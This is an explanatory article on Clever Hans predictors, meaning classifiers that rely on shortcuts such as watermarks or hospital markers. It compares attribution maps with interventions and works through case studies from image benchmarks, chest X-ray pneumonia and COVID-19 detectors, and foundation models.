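# Attribution Maps and Interventions as Tests of Whether a Model Is Right for the Right Reason

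## Right answers for the wrong reasons, and two ways to look for them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse", to a picture. Its makers train it by adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of labelled pictures. They then measure its accuracy on similar pictures held out of training. High accuracy shows that the classifier usually labels pictures of that kind correctly, but not which part of each picture it relies on. If many of the horse photographs in both sets carry the same watermark, a classifier can reach high accuracy by responding to the watermark, and it will then fail on horse photographs without it.

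A shortcut is a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the data. Watermarks, backgrounds and the markers hospitals place on X-rays can act as shortcuts. A model whose correct answers depend on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

Researchers look for such models in two ways. They compute an attribution map, also called a saliency or relevance map, which gives each part of an input a score meant to express how much that part contributed to the prediction. Or they carry out an intervention, in which they change one feature of the input, or one value inside the model, while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. Researchers can map the whole input at once without suspecting any particular feature, but they usually need a suspicion before they intervene,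 since they have to think of the watermark before they can remove it.

### The horse and the questioner

Hans was a horse who performed in Germany in the early twentieth century. His owner, Mr. von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his right forefoot. He appeared to read, count, add, and know the calendar. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that explained the performance, with two colleagues keeping the records, and reported them in *Clever Hans*.

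The main experiment varied what the questioner knew. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them. In some tests the questioner knew the number, and in others nobody present could see the card. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31 right.

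Hans therefore depended on something supplied by a questioner who knew the answer. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear questions spoken inwardly. Pfungst tested sight instead, fitting Hans with large blinders and having the questioner stand in or out of view. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In another 11 tests, Hans strained so hard to look that Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 18% of these correctly. Hans wore the blinders in all the tests, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

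An earlier attempt used smaller blinders, which blocked the cue only some of the time. Hans was right in 24% of 25 "not seen" tests, but another 39 tests were doubtful, and in those he was right 72% of the time. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as "not seen", which gives a pooled success rate of about 53% and would suggest that Hans hardly needed to see. An experiment that removes a feature incompletely can make a feature that matters look unimportant.

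Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. The questioner bent slightly forward after asking, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the right number came, which stopped it. Stop-watch timings gave only moderate support. For von Osten, the jerk clearly preceded the horse's response in more than half the measurements in only three of six series, partly because his movements were so hard to see. Pfungst settled the matter by giving the signals on purpose, so that "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". When he merely lowered his head, Hans began to tap in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14, and 26 tests of this kind came out the same way.

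### What it means for a prediction to rest on a feature

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used the name Clever Hans for models that decide by a spurious correlation. One was a classifier that recognised horse photographs by a source tag in the corner. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers seldom define the phenomenon formally. It equates Clever Hans behaviour with reliance on a shortcut, but "reliance" still needs a definition.

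Pfungst's experiments suggest how. To say that a prediction rests on a feature is to say that changing that feature alone would change the prediction. For a model with score $f$, an input $x$ and a replacement value $v$ for feature $i$, the effect of the change is

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = v).$$

The prediction depends on feature $i$ if $\Delta_i$ is large, but not, for that replacement, if $\Delta_i$ is zero. A model is a Clever Hans predictor if, on the inputs it gets right, the features with large effects are shortcuts.

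The definition leaves the experimenter to choose $v$. Fading a watermark slightly can have a different effect from deleting it. To test whether a feature matters at all, experimenters usually use an ablation, which removes the feature or replaces it with a neutral value. The word "alone" is also hard to satisfy, because something has to fill the space where the watermark was. A grey rectangle may make the picture an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised this objection to experiments that alter pixels, since a score may drop simply because the network was not trained on such images.

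Interventions can also change a network's activations, the values it computes between input and output. Activation patching, for example, replaces an activation with one the network computed for a different input.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what people wanted the model to do, so no intervention can determine it. For example, a model that labels a picture "cow" because of the grass is using a shortcut, but grass is a good reason to label a picture "pasture".

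### Why test accuracy cannot reveal a shared shortcut

Machine learning developers usually check a model on a held-out test set. They split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but it cannot catch one that relies on a shortcut, because the random split puts the shortcut in both parts.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been classifying by location.

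At least three rules solve the original task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. If two rules give the same answer on every picture from a data source, they have the same accuracy on every test set from that source, however large. Similarly, as long as von Osten knew the answers to his questions, Hans would have kept scoring near 98%, even after years of testing. Separating the rules requires making or finding pictures on which they disagree.

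The problem also occurs with real data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. But its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same newsgroups, so the word was as useful in the test as in training.

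### How attribution maps work

All the methods below start from a trained network and one input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, such as the pixel values of a picture. The network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and each method returns a number for each $x_i$, or for each region of the picture. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap.

**The plain gradient.** The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a very small change in each input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used its magnitude as a map:

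$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

For colour pictures they took the largest magnitude among a pixel's colour channels. They justify the method by starting from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given picture a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the gradient. The higher a pixel's value, the more a small change to that pixel affects the score. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels, so the method is very fast.

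**Gradient times input.** A rate of change is not yet a contribution, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explained with an investment example. Suppose that capital after ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, which is the right guide to where the next dollar should go. But of the final 115,000 dollars, the first investment produced 105,000 and the second 10,000. To get the contributions one multiplies each gradient by the input:

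$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, pointed out that this product is a first-order estimate of how much the score would change if the input were zero. Gradient times input therefore predicts the result of an ablation from the slope at the original input, without running the ablation. The prediction is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a network, because the slope may change between the original input and zero.

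**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the slope over the whole distance. Their method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

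In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores add up exactly to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, the picture's score minus the baseline's score. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change.

The original paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method with a short list of desirable properties. Other researchers later found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of axioms under which the method is unique within a class of attribution methods.

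**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP treats the output score as a quantity to share out. It begins with the whole score at the output neuron and works backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to $j$. The shares at each neuron add up to what it had, so the pixel scores add up to $S_c(x)$. The common ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid division by values near zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues list several further rules: one handles positive and negative contributions separately, another uses only the squared weights, and a third divides relevance equally. LRP is therefore a family of methods,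 and two LRP maps of the same prediction can differ.

The formula contains no gradient, yet for many networks the ε-rule amounts to gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues gave the proof. If the denominator includes the neuron's bias (the constant added to its inputs), it equals the activation $a_j$ of an active neuron. Relevance that travels back through two layers, from neuron $k$ through $j$ to $i$, then comes to

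$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\cdot a_k = a_i\, w_{ij}\, w_{jk}.$$

The intermediate activations cancel, leaving the activation of $i$ times the gradient along that path. According to Ancona and colleagues, the equivalence holds when the network's only nonlinear component is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Image networks use ReLUs widely. Under this equivalence, the ε-rule has the same problem as gradients where a function is flat, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding it.

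**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images when they wrote, produces a stack of feature maps at each convolutional layer, each a small grid that records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first computes how strongly each feature map $A^k$ affects the class score $y^c$, by averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

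$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU restricts the map to regions that count in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. The maps differ clearly from class to class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat. They are also coarse, because software enlarges them to the size of the picture from the grid of the last convolutional layer, which has 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. A small watermark may therefore be hard to tell apart from whatever lies next to it.

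**LIME and SHAP.** Two other popular methods never look inside the model. They query it on altered inputs, and so lie between attribution maps and interventions. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, divides a picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the versions closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It measures how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of known features, and takes a weighted average over all such sets:

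$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so practical versions fill them in with values from other data or with averages. Both methods make many small interventions and then reduce the results to one number per feature, which loses any information about how the features act together.

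Attribution maps are hard to check by eye. Suppose a map for the label "horse" highlights the corner of the picture. The model may be relying on the corner, or it may be relying on the horse and the map may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues and Ancona and colleagues both describe this difficulty, and Ancona and colleagues add that people tend to prefer maps that match their expectations, even when another map is closer to what the network does. The degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes is called its faithfulness.

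### A watermark and a horse, worked through

A model with two inputs is enough to make the methods disagree. Let $w$ be the strength of a watermark and $h$ the strength of a horse shape, and let the score for "horse" be

$$f(w,h) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-w) + 0.2h.$$

The watermark part is a function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show how gradients fail. It rises from 0 to 1 as $w$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For a picture with a strong watermark and a clear horse, $w = 2$ and $h = 1$, so $f = 1 - 0 + 0.2 = 1.2$.

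At $w = 2$ the watermark part is flat, so the gradient for the watermark is 0. The gradient for the horse is 0.2. A gradient map of this prediction would highlight the horse and leave the watermark dark.

The interventions point to the watermark instead. Setting $w$ to 0 lowers the score by 1.0, to $1 - 1 + 0.2 = 0.2$, while setting $h$ to 0 lowers it by only 0.2, to 1.0. By the definition above, the model is a Clever Hans predictor, because its prediction rests mainly on the watermark. The gradient of zero is still correct as a rate of change, since fading the watermark from 2 to 1.9 leaves the score at 1.2, but it does not measure the watermark's contribution.

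Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero recovers that contribution. Along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, the slope with respect to $w$ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change in $w$, which is 2, gives a score of 1.0. The slope with respect to $h$ is 0.2 throughout and $h$ changes by 1, so its score is 0.2. The two scores sum to $f(2,1) = 1.2$, as completeness requires when $f(0,0) = 0$.

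| Method | Watermark | Horse shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.2 |
| LRP, ε-rule with biases counted | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| SHAP, with zero for unknown features | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Drop in score when the feature goes to zero | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In the LRP row, the missing 1.0 goes to the constant 1 in the formula, which is a bias and belongs to no input. If the biases are left out of the denominators, the constant gets nothing and the whole 1.2 goes to the horse. LRP can also give different attributions to two networks that have the same outputs on all inputs, an objection raised by Sundararajan and colleagues. For example, $w - \text{ReLU}(w-1) + 0.2h$ equals $f$ for every value of $w$ and $h$, but for a network built that way, LRP with biases left out of the denominators assigns 1.0 to the watermark and 0.2 to the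 horse.

Flat regions matter in trained networks too. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. On a correctly classified sequence, gradient times input failed to highlight GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and it highlighted both patterns.

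Two conditions must hold for integrated gradients and the intervention to agree. The first is that both use the same reference point. With a baseline of $w = 1$, integrated gradients would give the watermark a score of 0, and setting $w$ to 1 would leave the prediction unchanged. Someone who mistook a faint watermark for no watermark would wrongly conclude from either method that the model doesn't use the shortcut.

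The other condition is that the features contribute separately, as $w$ and $h$ do here. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they do not, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives each of them one half. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective." Setting either input to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so the prediction depends on both, even though integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

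## Shortcuts found by attribution maps in working classifiers

Attribution maps owe much of their reputation to a few cases where researchers mapped an accurate model's predictions and found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately introduced. Because a map can be wrong, the researchers also needed other evidence. Some edited the pictures, some tested the model on data from elsewhere, and some compared pictures with and without the suspected feature. These checks vary considerably in strength, and in some of the best-known cases they provided most of the evidence for the shortcut.

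### The tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, measures edges and texture in many small patches, condenses the measurements into one long list of numbers, and scores the list with a linear model. The network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that do not. On horses the two nearly tied, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

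Bach and colleagues extended LRP to Fisher vectors and used it to map both the neural network and the Fisher vector classifier. The network's maps highlighted the horse. The classifier's map showed almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found such tags, which the benchmark's users had overlooked for years, on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and the test data.

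Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the tag mattered by editing pictures. When they erased it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, which showed that it needed the tag to classify that picture correctly. The network's output hardly changed. They then placed a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse, but it reported one after they pasted the tag into the corner. The tag could therefore produce the answer "horse" with no horse in the picture, much as Pfungst could make Hans tap by lowering his head.

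For a broader test than editing individual pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse photographs into those with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the horses in the tagged group, while the network did about equally well on both. This comparison alone would be weak evidence, since the tagged photographs all came from one horse-themed website and may have been easier for other reasons. The edits rule out that explanation for the edited pictures.

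The tag cannot explain all of the classifier's success, because four fifths of the horse photographs lack it. Many of those show riding competitions, and there the classifier's maps highlighted the hurdles. Both models did better on pictures with hurdles, but this does not show that both relied on them, because a horse that jumps a hurdle towards the camera also has a distinctive tall, narrow outline. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network did not use the hurdles. Comparing performance on pictures with and without hurdles could not have separated these two explanations. However, the conclusion depends entirely on the maps, and erasing the hurdles would test it directly.

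### SpRAy: sorting the maps of a whole class

A few reassuring maps do not show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, and reading thousands of them takes too long. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group similar maps, so that a person has to inspect only a few groups. It works on one class at a time:

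1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ maps. Let $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link, and 0 otherwise.
4. Form the matrix $L = D - W$, known as the graph Laplacian, where $W$ holds the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links each map has. Compute its eigenvalues, a set of $n$ numbers that characterise the matrix, and sort them from smallest to largest.
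5. Look for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters. Assign the maps to clusters and inspect them.

The eigenvalues count clusters because each group of maps with no links to the rest contributes exactly one eigenvalue of zero. Suppose that three maps highlight a horse and all have links to one another, while two maps highlight a tag and have a link to each other. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two strategies. Real groups are seldom so separate. A weak link of weight 0.1 between a horse map and a tag map raises the second eigenvalue from 0 to about 0.08, but the next one is still near 2, so the jump remains easy to see. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

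SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four clusters: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones. The photographs themselves formed a single cluster, and so did the network's maps. The four clusters therefore reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, not just which photographs were similar.

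The researchers already knew about the tag, but with SpRAy they found a new shortcut in the deep network, which Bach and colleagues had described as ignoring context. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edges. In aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. SpRAy isolated a small cluster of aeroplane maps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this pattern when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

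High relevance at the border could mean that the network responds to the colour blue, to the lack of detail, or to the streaks that repeated pixels leave. To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the pictures in other ways and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the score. Random noise lowered it most, followed by a random plain colour and then sky blue. For photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score, and did so more at the top and bottom than at the sides. So the network had learned to respond to plain, sky-coloured areas above and below the object. The padding experiment was needed to identify this property because the maps had only located the areas. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the network did not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes.

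Later work made SpRAy easier to use on large datasets. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) feeds an intermediate result of the clustering into a program that plots each map as a point in two dimensions, so people can spot unusual groups by eye. The 2026 reproducibility study tried the method on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, and obtained two distinct clusters, one for classification by colour and one for classification by shape.

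SpRAy can reveal a shortcut in this way only if the shortcut makes some maps differ from others. If every horse photograph had the same tag in the same corner, all the maps might look alike and form one cluster. Someone would then have to notice the bright corner by looking at the maps, as Bach and colleagues did.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's identity

X-rays from different hospitals differ in ways that have nothing to do with illness. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the effects of these differences using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

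The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data reached 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined figure is higher because it includes comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and recognising the hospital is enough to get those right. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861.

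The network scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, down from 0.931. That was no worse than its score within either of its own hospitals, so the drop reflects an inflated original score more than a special weakness on the Indiana X-rays.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

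| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on X-rays from their training hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but this gain never carried over to X-rays from Indiana. This result, from an intervention on the training data, is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 figure runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

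These results did not depend on attribution maps. Zech and colleagues did compute maps, but for a separate network trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Some of its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps show that a pneumonia network could use the token to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network did so. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identify the hospital. The maps divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

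### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken their positive and negative examples from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The positive examples were 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and the negative examples came from an NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays.

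Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how researchers found that their detector failed before they knew why. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop persisted even when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so normal-looking lungs in some infected patients could not fully explain it. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, but testing on X-rays from other hospitals could not identify them.

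For that, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that replaces the single baseline with an average over many reference pictures:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of COVID-negative training X-rays, and $\alpha$ is a random position on the line between the reference picture $x'$ and the input $x$. Averaging over reference pictures avoids an arbitrary choice of one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In positive X-rays they also frequently highlighted the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the frame than in negative X-rays.

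DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative X-ray's log odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the upper corners raised its log odds by 6.57, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

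The random patches make this a better test than just covering the marker. Any pasted patch can make the picture unlike the training images, but random patches leave similar unnatural edges, so the effect beyond theirs is due to what was in the marker or the shoulder patch. But the published figures describe single pictures or pairs, so they do not measure how much of the detector's overall accuracy depends on markers. The evidence that the detector relies on the diaphragm and the heart outline is weaker still, because it comes mainly from the maps.

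The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce realistic pictures, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as genuine disease would, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered pictures to the new class. This confirms that the important features were among those the network changed, but because it changed many at once, the result doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

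Testing at other hospitals can also miss shortcuts. Networks could determine a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body about as well on images from new hospitals as on the original ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of disease. They based this on the measured loss of half the performance and a judgement about how much of the rest came from shortcuts common to both datasets.

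### Models trained without labels

Developers now often train a small classifier on top of a foundation model, a large network that has learned general-purpose representations from unlabelled or loosely labelled data. A shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. Their 2024 paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

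A foundation model has no "horse" score to explain. It turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$ and treats two pictures as similar when the product $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x')\rangle$ is large. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore mapped the similarity with a method called BiLRP. It computes an ordinary LRP map for each number in both lists and combines them:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big).$$

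The symbol $\otimes$ means that every score in one map is multiplied by every score in the other. This gives a relevance score for each pair of regions, one from each picture, and shows which regions the model matched.

One model, PubMedCLIP, had been trained on medical images and their captions. The researchers used its representations to train a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from NIH and from the online collection of positive cases that DeGrave and colleagues had used. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. On the online collection alone, which also contains negative cases, accuracy fell to 75.2%, and the classifier misclassified 40% of the negative X-rays as COVID-19. BiLRP maps of two COVID-positive X-rays attributed their similarity to text printed on both. Reliance on text would explain the false positives, since positive and negative X-rays in that collection can have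 similar annotations. But the 40% comes from only 25 negative X-rays, which came from varied sources and may differ from the NIH X-rays in other ways.

The evidence is better for three general-purpose image models. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned by matching altered versions of the same picture. For two photographs of garbage trucks, the maps showed CLIP matching a logo in the corner and the other two models matching the trucks. For fish, the maps showed all three responding to the people in the photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers on each model to distinguish eight types of truck or 16 types of fish. They tested the truck classifiers on pictures that all had an added logo, and the fish classifiers on pictures that all contained people. They used an ordinary supervised network for comparison.

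| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is persuasive because the maps implied that the logo would lower CLIP's accuracy but not that of SimCLR or Barlow Twins, and the test could have shown otherwise but did not. Removing the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text brought its accuracy with logos back to 85.0%. The fish test is less conclusive because the researchers selected photographs with people instead of adding people to photographs. Pictures with people may be harder in other respects, as the supervised network's loss of two points suggests. SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost more than that, but CLIP lost only slightly more.

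Kauffmann and colleagues describe their work as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in anomaly detection, a branch of unsupervised learning in which programs learn what normal examples look like and flag departures. It compared maps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of the true defects and found that every model it examined sometimes flagged the right picture because of the wrong region. This result is only as reliable as the maps, since a faulty map would also miss the defect.

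### Shortcuts that maps can miss

Some shortcuts are spread over the whole picture, unlike those easiest to recognise on a map, which all occupied a small, definite place. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that inspects photographs of manufactured products by comparing each with photographs of flawless ones. Ordinary pixel maps looked largely reassuring because most of the relevance lay on the actual defect, though some fell on the background. The researchers then attributed the same predictions to fine and coarse detail, and found that the background's contribution came mostly from very fine detail unrelated to defects.

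They checked this by switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs that smooths out such detail. The share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though picture quality had improved. When they blurred the inputs so that the program could no longer use fine detail, its performance under the new method returned to about the original level. A pixel map assigns relevance to places in an image, so it was poorly suited to finding a shortcut that consisted of a texture present almost everywhere.

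Medical images contain such shortcuts too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each test for one kind of shortcut, and found that positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast. A map might highlight the lungs in a sharper X-ray, which would probably reassure a doctor even if the classifier relied on sharpness. The detector networks can show that a shortcut is available in the data, but not whether a particular diagnostic model uses it. Zech and colleagues met a similar problem at Mount Sinai, where a network could tell emergency department X-rays from inpatient X-rays every time. The researchers noticed only after looking through the X-rays themselves that the emergency department's scanners came from another manufacturer and that the system stored their images with light and dark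 reversed.

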